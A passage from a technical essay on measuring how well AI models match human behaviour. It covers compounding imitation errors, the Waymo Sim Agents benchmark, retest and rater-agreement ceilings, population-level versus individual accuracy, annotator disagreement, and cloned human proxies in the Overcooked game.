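With e = 0.01 and T = 20, the expected totals can differ by at most 2.1 points out of 20. With T = 400, the formula gives a bound of 802, which is uninformative because only 400 points are available. If the distance is at most 0.01 in every situation, not just on average, a more careful calculation lowers the bound to 303.

A loss that large can happen. For example, a person might walk a narrow path, earning 1 point per step and never falling off. A model that falls off with probability 0.01 at each step and can't climb back would lose 303 points on average over 400 steps. If it could climb back straight away and lost only the point for the step on which it fell, it would lose 4 on average. An open-loop test on the person's walk would give the model the same score in both cases.

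*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. It proves that without further assumptions no learning method can avoid this growth, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice along the way.

Researchers also need to know e to use the formula, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that total variation doesn't correspond to any proper scoring rule. In general, e is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, but researchers can't determine the divergence from the records either. Using Model A's whole cross-entropy in place of the divergence would show only that e is at most 0.68, when it is really 0.1.

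Total variation can also be the same for very different errors. Suppose a person chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the model uses a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The distance is 0.01, as on the narrow path, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002 per step, compared with 0.01 on the path. KL divergences add up over the steps of a sequence, so after 400 steps the total for the coin is 0.08. By the same inequality, the distance between the two distributions of whole sequences is at most 0.2, and the difference in expected reward is at most 80 points.

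Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also compare whole sequences in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, but reach a more hopeful result. They show that when a policy is cloned by minimising cross-entropy, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to T instead of T². This assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that one rule covers every step, and that the model can represent the expert exactly. For experts who act at random, they prove that T² is unavoidable in the worst case. People do vary their choices, and nobody knows whether a given model could represent them exactly, so the hopeful result may not apply to human data. The supporting experiments, on games and walking, used trained programs as the experts.

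Closed-loop testing shows how a model responds to its own mistakes, but once a simulated driver leaves the recorded path, there is no record of what a person would have done from there. Researchers then have to compare summaries, such as typical speeds or the number of collisions.

### One recorded future per scene

The driverless-car company Waymo has a public benchmark that does this for traffic. Developers test driving software in simulation, and the simplest way to add other road users is to replay their recorded movements. But if the car being tested brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind it carries on as before and hits it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replay makes other drivers look much more aggressive than they are, while drivers that follow simple hand-written rules are too accommodating.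 They set up the benchmark to encourage simulated drivers that fall between these extremes.

Each model entered in Waymo's Sim Agents challenge gets a map and about one second of recorded movement, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The aim is to match the full range of what people might have done, but only one future is recorded for each history, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

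The score compares that one future with the 32 simulated ones. For each road user, it pools a measurement such as speed from every moment of all 32 runs and sorts the values into a histogram. It then finds the share of simulated values in the same bin as each recorded value, and takes the geometric average of these shares over the eight seconds. The original version did this for nine measurements, covering motion, distance to other objects and to the road edge, collisions, and leaving the road, then combined the results in a weighted average. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the 2025 version added running red lights, with a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for collisions.

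Montali and colleagues also scored the recorded drive itself by submitting 32 copies of it. The table compares their results with the 2025 leaderboard scores listed in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 0.399 |
| Best model listed | 0.645 | 0.786 |
| Recorded drive | 0.722 | 0.833 |

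(Lu and colleagues credit the 0.833 to a 2024 paper, so it may come from an older version of the metric.)

A simulation that exactly reproduces the recorded behaviour still scores below 1, because the histograms ignore timing. If a car spends four seconds at 20 mph and four at 30 mph, half of the pooled simulated speeds fall in each bin, so every recorded moment gets a likelihood of 0.5.

Montali and colleagues call the recorded drive's score a practical upper bound, and the true human policy would score lower. At a junction where half of drivers turn left, a perfect model of that policy would turn left in about half of its 32 runs. If the recorded driver turned left, the other runs would mostly lower the model's score, whereas the 32 copies of the recorded drive all turn left. With only one recorded future per scene, nobody can calculate how much lower the true policy would score. Part of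 the gap between 0.786 and 0.833 is probably human randomness, which no model could predict.

The benchmark also isn't a proper scoring rule, at least for collisions, because it averages likelihoods across scenes without taking logarithms, like the improper score described earlier. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the paths. A simulator that produced collisions at random at that rate would score about 0.92 on average, while one that never produced them would score about 0.96. Several 2023 entrants designed their models to avoid collisions, which Montali and colleagues say could be seen as cutting off the tail of the real driving distribution.

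Most of those recorded collisions probably never happened. Cornelisse attributes them to labelling errors, since the data shows ordinary driving, and found that another 16.3% of the paths appeared to leave the road. When Cornelisse removed every collision and departure from the road, the recorded drives scored only 0.72, less than exact copies with the errors left in. The number of collisions within a run hardly affects the score. On scenes without recorded collisions, adding one collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the recorded drive's score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding one at every moment of a single run barely changed it.

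The benchmark does show how errors build up when a model's predictions depend on its own earlier actions. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a model that predicts paths. It scored 0.575 when it made a new plan every half second, but 0.338 when it made one ten times a second, each time starting from where its last plan had left everyone. The lower score is barely better than the 0.324 from assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, with some random noise added. The 2023 winner was the only entrant that had trained its model in closed loop. Lu and colleagues did not train their model that way, but its errors build up more slowly. By the end of eight seconds, its road users are off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as in the recordings.

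A high realism score doesn't guarantee good driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. Programs trained mainly by self-play, with a little human data to keep them close to human habits, scored 0.725 but crashed less and completed more of their journeys.

The benchmark also doesn't test the situation it was created for, in which traffic reacts to a car running new software. Entrants simulate that car along with the rest of the traffic and upload finished paths, so the score can't show how their traffic would respond to a different car. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the traffic with driving software that entrants don't control. That would show whether simulated drivers react, but there would still be no recording of how people would have reacted to the same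 car.

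## What counts as the truth when people are inconsistent or disagree?

Suppose drivers at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time. Each driver might choose at random, or half of them might always turn left and the other half always right. A model that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 describes every driver correctly in the first case but none in the second. If the data include only one turn per driver, the model's cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

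### Randomness within people and differences between them

The entropy of a population's actions A in situation S splits into two parts:

H(A|S) = H(A|S, person) + I(A; person|S)

H(A|S, person) is the average entropy of individual people's policies, which is the randomness that remains once we know who is acting. I(A; person|S), the mutual information between the action and the person, is how much knowing who is acting reduces the entropy. It also equals the average KL divergence from each person's policy to the pooled policy, so a perfect model of the population is wrong by exactly this much, on average, as a model of its members.

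The table shows the split, in nats, for three pairs of people who each make half of their pair's choices.

| | Total | Within people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One goes left 90% of the time, the other 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three pairs go left half the time overall, so a record of anonymous single choices can't distinguish them. Researchers have to watch the same people more than once.

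Suppose we record ten choices in a row from one of the pair who never vary. A pooled policy without memory gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so it scores 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 nats for the run. A policy that guesses the first choice and then predicts that the person will repeat it scores 0.69, all from the first choice. The policies also generate different behaviour. The memoryless policy can produce 1,024 equally likely runs, and only two of them, all left and all right, look like something either person would do. An assistant that practised with this policy would learn to wait for each choice before acting, although with either real person it could plan ahead after the first.

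Memory helps because earlier choices are evidence of who is acting. For the pair who go left 90% and 10% of the time, a model that updates the probability of each person after every choice has an expected score of at most 3.94 nats over ten choices. The person's own randomness accounts for 3.25 nats, and the initial uncertainty about which person is acting adds at most ln 2, or 0.69.

Often researchers don't know who somebody is but do know their age or politics. The differences between people then split again:

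I(A; person|S) = I(A; group|S) + I(A; person|S, group)

A model given only each person's group can capture differences between groups, but not differences between people in the same group.

### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers usually measure how consistent people are by asking them the same questions again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 US adults each talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model various kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's first set of answers.

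Studies like this often report normalised accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when retested. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives the result from the original version of the study as 85% (other accounts give 86%). The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports plain accuracy alongside the retest rate. The middle column below shows the normalised accuracy. The last column rescales the results so that giving everyone the most common answer scores 0% and matching the retest rate scores 100%.

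| Prediction on 150 survey questions | Accuracy | Share of retest | Progress from common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

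Normalised accuracy makes weak models look good. The demographic simulation scores 76%, but predicting the same fixed list of answers for everyone scores 75%. The interview simulation does learn a lot about individuals, but its score of 87% is only about halfway from that 75% baseline to 100%.

A later dataset, Twin-2K-500, gave a similar figure. It holds more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. Simulations built from it matched people's answers 71.7% of the time, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when retested. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that the same simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for, and that benchmarks like these don't establish how much human data collection a simulation could replace.

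Park and colleagues' simulations did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the simulations' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29. Giving the simulations two hours of a person's life story did not improve predictions of how that person would split money.

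A retest can also have too few participants to give a precise human score. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, then tested whether a language model could use part of the interview to predict the person's other views, such as whether more accurate cameras would make them more supportive of surveillance. The best models scored 7 to 9 percentage points below the human retest score of 84.8%. But only 18 of the 54 participants took the retest after 14 days, and the researchers dropped five after checking their demographic details for consistency. With 13 people left, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from 80.0% to 89.7%, so the gap could be as small as 2 points or as large as 14. The models did worse at predicting how people would change their minds when given new facts.

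### How a model can beat the retest

Models can exceed the retest score, which many researchers call a human ceiling. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will answer yes twice 49% of the time and no twice 9% of the time, so their two answers agree 58% of the time. A model that always predicts yes matches the person's answer 70% of the time, and dividing by 58% gives it a normalised accuracy of 121%. A model that had learned the person's policy exactly, and sampled its answers from it, would match only 58% of the time.

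Someone who gives answer a with probability p(a) each time will repeat themselves with probability Σ p(a)², while the best single guess is right with probability max p(a), which is at least as high. A perfect imitator should therefore match a person's answers as often as the person does on a retest, but a predictor that always picks the most likely answer can score higher without behaving like the person. Something similar seems to have happened in Park and colleagues' economic games. Models they trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, closer to the retest than any other simulation, but they did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

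A retest does provide a strict limit if the model outputs probabilities and the researchers use the Brier score. The expected score, where lower is better, is

Σ (p(a) − q(a))² + 1 − Σ p(a)²

The retest rate estimates Σ p(a)² directly. For the person who says yes 70% of the time, the second part of the formula is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, the lowest expected score any forecast can have. The exact policy achieves this score, while the model that always predicts yes scores 0.60. The retest rate can't be used this way for cross-entropy, because two answers per person are not enough to estimate an entropy without bias. Park and colleagues collected probabilities from their simulations for 200 participants and scored them with this formula, but their main comparisons still use accuracy.

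All of this assumes the second answer is a fresh draw from the same policy. A retest makes people look more consistent than they are if they repeat their first answer from memory, and less consistent if they have changed their minds, which is more likely over a longer gap. For 108 of 131 survey questions, consistency over two weeks in Park and colleagues' study was higher than the reliability an earlier study had estimated from interviews two years apart. The same model would probably look better judged against a two-year retest, even though its predictions would be no more accurate.

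### Comparing people with each other

When asking the same people again is impractical, researchers often compare different people's answers, as Zhou and colleagues did to set a standard for simulated customers. This measures how much people agree with each other, rather than how consistent each person is. If 70% of a population would always say yes and 30% would always say no, two people chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, the same rate at which the wavering person in the example above agrees with themselves. But each person here would repeat their own answer every time, so a model with enough information about each person could be right 100% of the time.

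Comparisons with an average are also easy to misread. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can rate the quality of scientific figures, reports that a model's ratings fell within one point of the human average 93.4% of the time, while pairs of human raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against calling this superhuman, because the model is compared with an average and each human with another individual. Suppose half of all raters give a figure 2 points and half give it 4. Two raters are then within one point of each other half the time, while a model that outputs the average, 3, is within one point of every rater even though none of them gives a 3.

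Test theory treats each human score as a true score plus independent noise. If r is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores, two equally noisy raters correlate at r, while a model that outputs the true scores correlates with either of them at √r. For example, if two raters correlate at 0.64, a perfect model would reach 0.80. This is why *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) concludes that agreement between two human graders generally underestimates what a grading program could achieve, and more so when the graders are noisy.

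Researchers don't always take this into account. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand abstract words, uses the correlation between two panels of raters as its human ceiling and describes it as the highest correlation a noiseless model could be expected to reach. By the argument above, a noiseless model should exceed that ceiling, because only the human ratings it is compared with would be noisy.

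With enough raters, a single rater's agreement with the consensus can be far below the best a model could achieve. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of second-language speakers. One trained rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62, while the theoretical maximum for a perfect model was 0.99. A program that scores 0.7 would beat the typical rater but still fall far short of the maximum. Both comparisons are legitimate, but "above the human ceiling" describes only the comparison with a single rater.

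### When the reference is a noisy experiment

Some benchmarks compare models with the results of published experiments, where the noise comes from the limited number of participants. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies of judgement, economic games and social psychology with language models in place of the participants, and applied the original statistical analysis to the models' answers.

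One of the two scores compares the sizes of the effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects by a penalty for differences in their average or spread. If the human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the simulated ones are 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is 1, but the score is only 0.05.

The best simulation scored 0.265. To estimate the highest achievable score, Liu and colleagues assumed that each published effect was exactly right and simulated pairs of replications with the original numbers of participants. These scored 0.928 against each other, so the best simulation reached about 29% of the ceiling. Its effects were roughly the right size overall, but it predicted poorly which would be large and which small. No simulation's effects had a correlation above 0.31 with the human effects.

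The calculation of that ceiling used no new participants and allows only for chance in who was sampled. The original studies date from 1946 to 2007 and mostly used educated Western participants. If people now respond differently, a real replication would score below 0.928. But it would have to score far lower for the simulations to compare well with it, which seems unlikely, particularly as the researchers chose effects that others had already replicated. A better reason for caution is that most of the ten models tested were small, fast versions.

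The other score measures whether people and simulations support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Comparing significance labels would be crude, since a study with p = 0.049 and one with p = 0.051 offer nearly the same evidence but get opposite labels. Liu and colleagues instead turn each result into a probability that the effect is real. In its simplest form, the score is the chance that both sides are right to reach the same conclusion:

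score = h · m + (1 − h)(1 − m)

where h is the probability based on the human data and m the one based on the simulation. With h = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the score is 0.26. With h = 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever the simulation does, so an inconclusive human study neither rewards nor punishes a model. The best simulation scored 0.53, when the strength of the human evidence would have allowed a score close to 1.

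### Individuals or populations?

A model can get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at describing the population. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 60% of the time, but it predicts a unanimous population. A model that predicts yes for a random 60 people matches the split exactly, but on average it is right about only 52 of the 100 people. In an evenly divided population, a model could be wrong about every person and still match the overall split.

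In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict people's answers on political parties, immigration and religion, and their reactions to a company scandal, while giving the models more information about each person step by step. They measured accuracy for individuals and total variation distance for the population. In 26% of the steps, one measure improved while the other got worse.

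In one of these steps, a model predicted people's views on immigration from 25% of the available information about each person instead of 12.5%. Its accuracy rose by 9% in relative terms, but the distance between its predicted population and the real one grew from 0.197 to 0.218. The extra information led the model to choose "quite good" for 44% of people, up from 35%, although only 31% had given that answer. In another step, on the company scandal, accuracy fell by 5% while the distance shrank by a fifth.

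Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem. As Wang and colleagues added simulated people, the distance stopped falling somewhere between 50 and 100 people, whereas with real people's answers it kept falling towards zero.

Park and colleagues found similar distortions in the simulations that did best on individual survey answers. The simulations' answers varied less than people's, with a standard deviation 87% as large. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in five published experiments by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher who used them to choose an experiment's sample size would recruit far too few participants.

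Some researchers therefore make the population the reference from the start. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, gambles and other choices. For each question, a model predicts what share of a group chose each option. The score is

100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from uniform guessing to people)

where the distance is total variation. If people split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 80/15/5, the distances are 0.1 and 0.367, and the score is 73. (In the actual benchmark, the lower figure in the fraction is an average over each dataset, because otherwise a question on which people split evenly would require dividing by zero.)

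The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than uniform guessing. Newer models may well do better, but one finding suggests that ordinary progress in chatbots won't help equally on all questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The further training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the training made the models worse.

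The researchers explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. Learning to predict text minimises the divergence from human data to the model, which favours covering the whole range of human answers. Training on human preferences minimises a divergence in the other direction, which favours settling on one good answer. That is reasonable for an assistant, which should usually give its best answer, but unsuitable for a model whose answers should vary as much as a population's do.

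The choice of population matters too. When Hu and colleagues asked five models for the answers of a particular group instead of everyone, the models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 points for men and women. These drops are probably worst cases, since the researchers picked questions on which groups differed a lot. Still, a good score for the whole population is weak evidence that a model can represent any particular part of it.

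### When several answers are defensible

Much of the human data in AI consists of judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers is more helpful. Developers often collect several ratings of each item and keep only the majority rating, which can hide a lot of disagreement. If 70% of people consider a comment toxic and a classifier labels it toxic, the classifier is 100% correct when scored against the majority label but 70% correct when scored against individual ratings.

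Part of that 30% could be carelessness, though. *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, which Gordon, Zhou and colleagues published in 2021, proposes correcting a classifier's score by using retests to separate slips from stable disagreement. Suppose raters repeat their own labels 82% of the time. If slips are independent and equally likely in both directions, each label has a 10% chance of being one, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Let x be the share of people who really consider the comment toxic. Then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.7, so x is 75%. Correcting for slips therefore raises the classifier's agreement with people from 70% to 75%, and the remaining 25% is stable disagreement.

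This calculation still assumes that each person has one settled answer, but a careful rater would sometimes accept more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects automated judges, which are language models that rate other AI systems' output in place of people. It compares forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, with response sets, in which a rater marks every option they consider reasonable.

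The two methods can favour different judges. Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is definitely toxic, 20% think it definitely isn't, and 40% find both answers reasonable but pick "not toxic" when forced to choose.

| Automated judge's answer | Matches forced choices | Raters who find it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40% | 80% |
| Not toxic | 60% | 60% |

Forced choice favours the judge that answers "not toxic", even though more people would object to its answer. Researchers can't detect this problem from the forced choices alone, because the choices would be the same if 40% of raters were sure the comment was toxic and 60% were sure it wasn't. In that population, the "not toxic" judge would be better.

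Guerdan and colleagues describe this as a chain. Errors alter people's stable views, then people who would accept several answers pick one by some habit, and the dataset records only the result. Researchers can in principle work backwards to the stable views, but they need to know the error rates and picking habits, which forced-choice data doesn't contain. The method also assumes that these are the same for every rater, which is hard to believe, especially of the picking habits.

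Researchers tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on a public collection of online comments. The judge selected by a standard method performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

Response sets also have a drawback, because a rater who can't be bothered to decide can mark everything. They are suitable when the aim is to avoid answers that people would find unreasonable. If the aim is to predict which button somebody will press, the forced choice is the behaviour to predict, including that person's habits in picking.

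### What the judgements are for

The right way to treat disagreement depends on why people were asked for their judgments. Coyne applies this idea to the different roles raters might have in training a chatbot. The table shows what this implies when seven out of ten raters call a reply offensive.

| Purpose of the ratings | Suitable raters | What a model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' standards | People who judge as the designers would | The designers' own answer, even if it is no |
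| Establish a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually the majority's yes |
| Find out what the community thinks | A representative sample | The 70% |
| Let the public decide | A random, representative group | Whatever a fair voting rule gives |

For the first two purposes, disagreement is a sign that somebody is mistaken, so agreement between raters is a sensible way to check the data and to score models. For the other two, Coyne argues that there is no reason to expect raters to agree, and that developers shouldn't use agreement to test the quality of the ratings. If 70% of the community finds a reply offensive, a dataset in which every rater calls it offensive is a bad record of the community.

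Public decisions also differ from surveys in that accuracy can't settle whose judgments should count. In 2022 a group led by Gordon introduced "jury learning", in which a developer chooses which groups of people should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. As Coyne recounts, the group acknowledged that giving proper weight to minority groups lowered the classifier's measured performance on comment toxicity. They argued that no classifier could satisfy everyone, so somebody had to choose. The lower score doesn't count against the classifier if the old reference it was measured against gave those groups too little weight.

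Coyne finds that developers often mix these purposes. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early chat assistant, OpenAI openly aimed to match its researchers' preferences, and it screened out many applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. That is consistent with wanting raters to apply the designers' standards. But OpenAI also told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whose idea of harmless to use. Anthropic gave its raters that year more freedom to interpret such words and did not filter them by agreement.

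Screening of this kind can also raise a human ceiling without anyone changing their mind. In a population that splits 70 to 30, two random people agree 58% of the time. If a developer rejects two thirds of the minority for disagreeing with the designers, the remaining raters split 87.5 to 12.5 and agree 78% of the time.

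## What happens when a policy copied from human data stands in for people?

People in recorded games can't react to an assistant, so researchers often test assistants with a human proxy cloned from the recordings. Carroll and colleagues established this method in 2019 with the game *Overcooked*. Tests with their proxy correctly identified agents that worked well only with copies of themselves. Later evidence suggests that such proxies are less reliable for choosing between agents that are all fairly good.

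### How the first proxy was made

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play in pairs in five kitchens. They got 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. They randomly split each kitchen's games in half and used behaviour cloning to train a model on each half. They then trained an agent with one model, BC, as its partner. The other model, H_Proxy, played the human in the tests, and they treated it as the "ground truth".

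Several decisions shaped this truth:

- They removed games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in the kitchen called Cramped Room, for example).
- Because they had so little data, they described the kitchen to the clones with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the positions of the other player and the nearest onion. None of the numbers described earlier moves.
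- The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over. A hand-written rule made a clone act at random once it had spent three time steps in the same position.
- They trained five clones on each half and picked one from each by hand, so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher than BC. Their reasoning was that a copy usually performs a little worse than the people it copies, so the clone playing the real human should be the better cook.

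Each of these choices is defensible, but together they made H_Proxy partly a record of how people played and partly a judgement about how a human cook ought to play. It also represented very few people, since half of 16 games involves at most 16 players. In two of the kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones scored well below the human average.

### What the proxy showed

Carroll and colleagues paired H_Proxy with several kinds of agent in runs of 400 time steps. Agents trained by self-play, or in a small population of other AI agents, did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with H_Proxy, they struggled to match even BC, the simple clone, in the same role. The agent that had trained with BC did much better with H_Proxy.

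They also trained an agent with H_Proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard". This agent trained with the same partner it was tested with, so its score estimated the best any agent could do with that partner. The clone-trained agent scored lower, which the researchers attribute to differences between BC and H_Proxy. Nobody can calculate this gap for real people, because no volunteer would play the millions of time steps needed to train a gold-standard agent.

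A small error in the human model could also be disastrous for a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of moves given a model of its partner. In two kitchens, the researchers paired a planner with H_Proxy. It did well when H_Proxy was also its model. When it used BC as its model instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made the planner and both clones always take their top choice, so no random move could break the loop. The failure therefore reflects the planner's reliance on exact predictions as much as the quality of the clone.

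### What people showed

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did better than both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave F(2,224) = 6.49 (p < .01). The effect was in the same direction as with H_Proxy, but weaker.

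The evidence is also a bit weaker than that figure suggests. The 224 degrees of freedom show that the analysis counted each game as a separate observation, although each person played several. The researchers had removed 41 games, about one in seven. In many of these, people mostly watched the AI or got in its way, probably because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the result was F(2,250) = 4.10, and the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). (The paper gives p < .01 for the overall test, but an F of 4.10 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to p = .018.) The researchers also improved their training settings after the user study and updated only the simulations, so the published results with H_Proxy and with people come from slightly different agents.

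Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always stepped right and then down, even when someone was in the way and going down first would have worked. People learned to keep out of its way. H_Proxy couldn't learn during a game, so it kept getting in the way. This adaptation should help self-play agents most, because they have the most quirks for a partner to learn.

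This guess is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and another factor probably contributed. The researchers say that BC was probably closer to H_Proxy than to a real person, which would have raised the clone-trained agent's score with the proxy. Adaptation would have raised the self-play agent's score with people. Both would make the effect look larger in simulation. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether people's scores with self-play agents rise during a game, as they should if people are learning.

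### Two clones can share a mistake

Suppose that when two cooks meet in a narrow corridor, people step aside 30% of the time on first meeting and 90% of the time if they have just bumped into each other. A clone given only the current state can't distinguish these cases, so if they are equally common in the data, it learns to step aside 60% of the time in both. A clone trained on the other half of the games learns the same thing.

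The KL divergence between the two clones is close to zero, but the divergence from people to either clone averages about 0.2 nats per meeting. An agent trained with one clone will never learn that people react to a collision, and a test with the other clone won't reveal the problem. More games wouldn't help, because splitting the data exposes only the errors that depend on which games are in each half. BC and H_Proxy shared everything else, including the pool of players, the filter, the 64 numbers, the type of network and the lack of memory. Both also learned only from games between two people, so neither had data on how people behave with an AI.

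The planner's failure shows that the clones differed, so a test with H_Proxy could still catch some mistakes. But other experiments suggest that agents score higher when their test partners were built the same way as their training partners. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, scored agents by their average reward with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half hand-built models of a cook who reasons about tasks. Agents trained with a similar mixture got much higher rewards than agents trained only with clones, although the two groups did about equally well on separate robustness tests. Knott and colleagues think the higher reward most likely came from the match between the training and test mixtures.

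Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured something similar in a game where two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. One type of agent averaged 280.1 points with new partners made in the same way as its training partners, but 232.6 with partners made in three other ways. Another type fell from 277.9 to 242.9. Agents trained with partners that had human-like reaction delays scored higher with the other kinds of partner, but every agent found the delayed partners hardest to play with. All the partners were AI agents and none were clones of people, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about H_Proxy.

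If shared errors favour agents trained with clones, a win for such an agent in a test with a proxy is weak evidence, but a loss is fairly strong evidence. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports such a loss. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), uses no human data and trains an agent with 32 self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. The FCP agent scored higher than a clone-trained agent when each played with a held-out clone, and again when they played with 114 people.

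This also supports the possibility that training with a clone helps mainly because a clone is more varied than a self-play partner, rather than because it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### The case for using a proxy anyway

A proxy is cheap, available at any hour and the same for every laboratory. Strouse and colleagues call theirs a "cheap proxy" for performance with people, and used it to decide which agents to test in a human study. This is probably the best use for a proxy, because developers may train hundreds of versions of an agent and can't recruit a hundred people for each. The main finding of 2019 also held up with people, although the effect was smaller.

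Cost is a much weaker reason to use a stand-in for people in the final test. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested three agents with 119 participants, who earned at most $10 each. Participant payments therefore came to less than $1,200, not counting recruitment fees and the researchers' time, and the sample was large enough to detect a significant difference in scores.

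Differences between people can be a bigger obstacle than money when testing agents with human players. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure how robust their agents were by having people play with them, but people differed so much that the study would have needed huge samples. Rare situations make testing harder still. If one game in 1,000 includes a partner who leaves the keyboard, a study of 200 games has only an 18% chance of including at least one such game, but about 100 would occur in a product used for 100,000 games.

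They therefore borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers write down specific inputs and the correct output for each. They put agents in situations where the right behaviour was obvious:

- Someone has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- The agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and should get out of the way.
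- The partner has stopped moving altogether, and the agent should notice this and take over the partner's work.

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planner scored 86% on unusual kitchens, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on partners that an agent should need memory to recognise, so higher scores were possible.

These tests sometimes gave different results from the average reward with held-out partners. Starting practice games from situations in the human recordings improved nearly all the test scores, but the average reward stayed the same or fell, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have dropped the technique.

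Unit tests use the designer's judgement of sensible behaviour as their reference, so they avoid the errors of a policy cloned from human data. But they don't measure how often people would create each situation. Knott and colleagues also left out situations where the right move depends on the partner's style, which are probably where an accurate model of people matters most.

### Does a proxy rank agents as people do?

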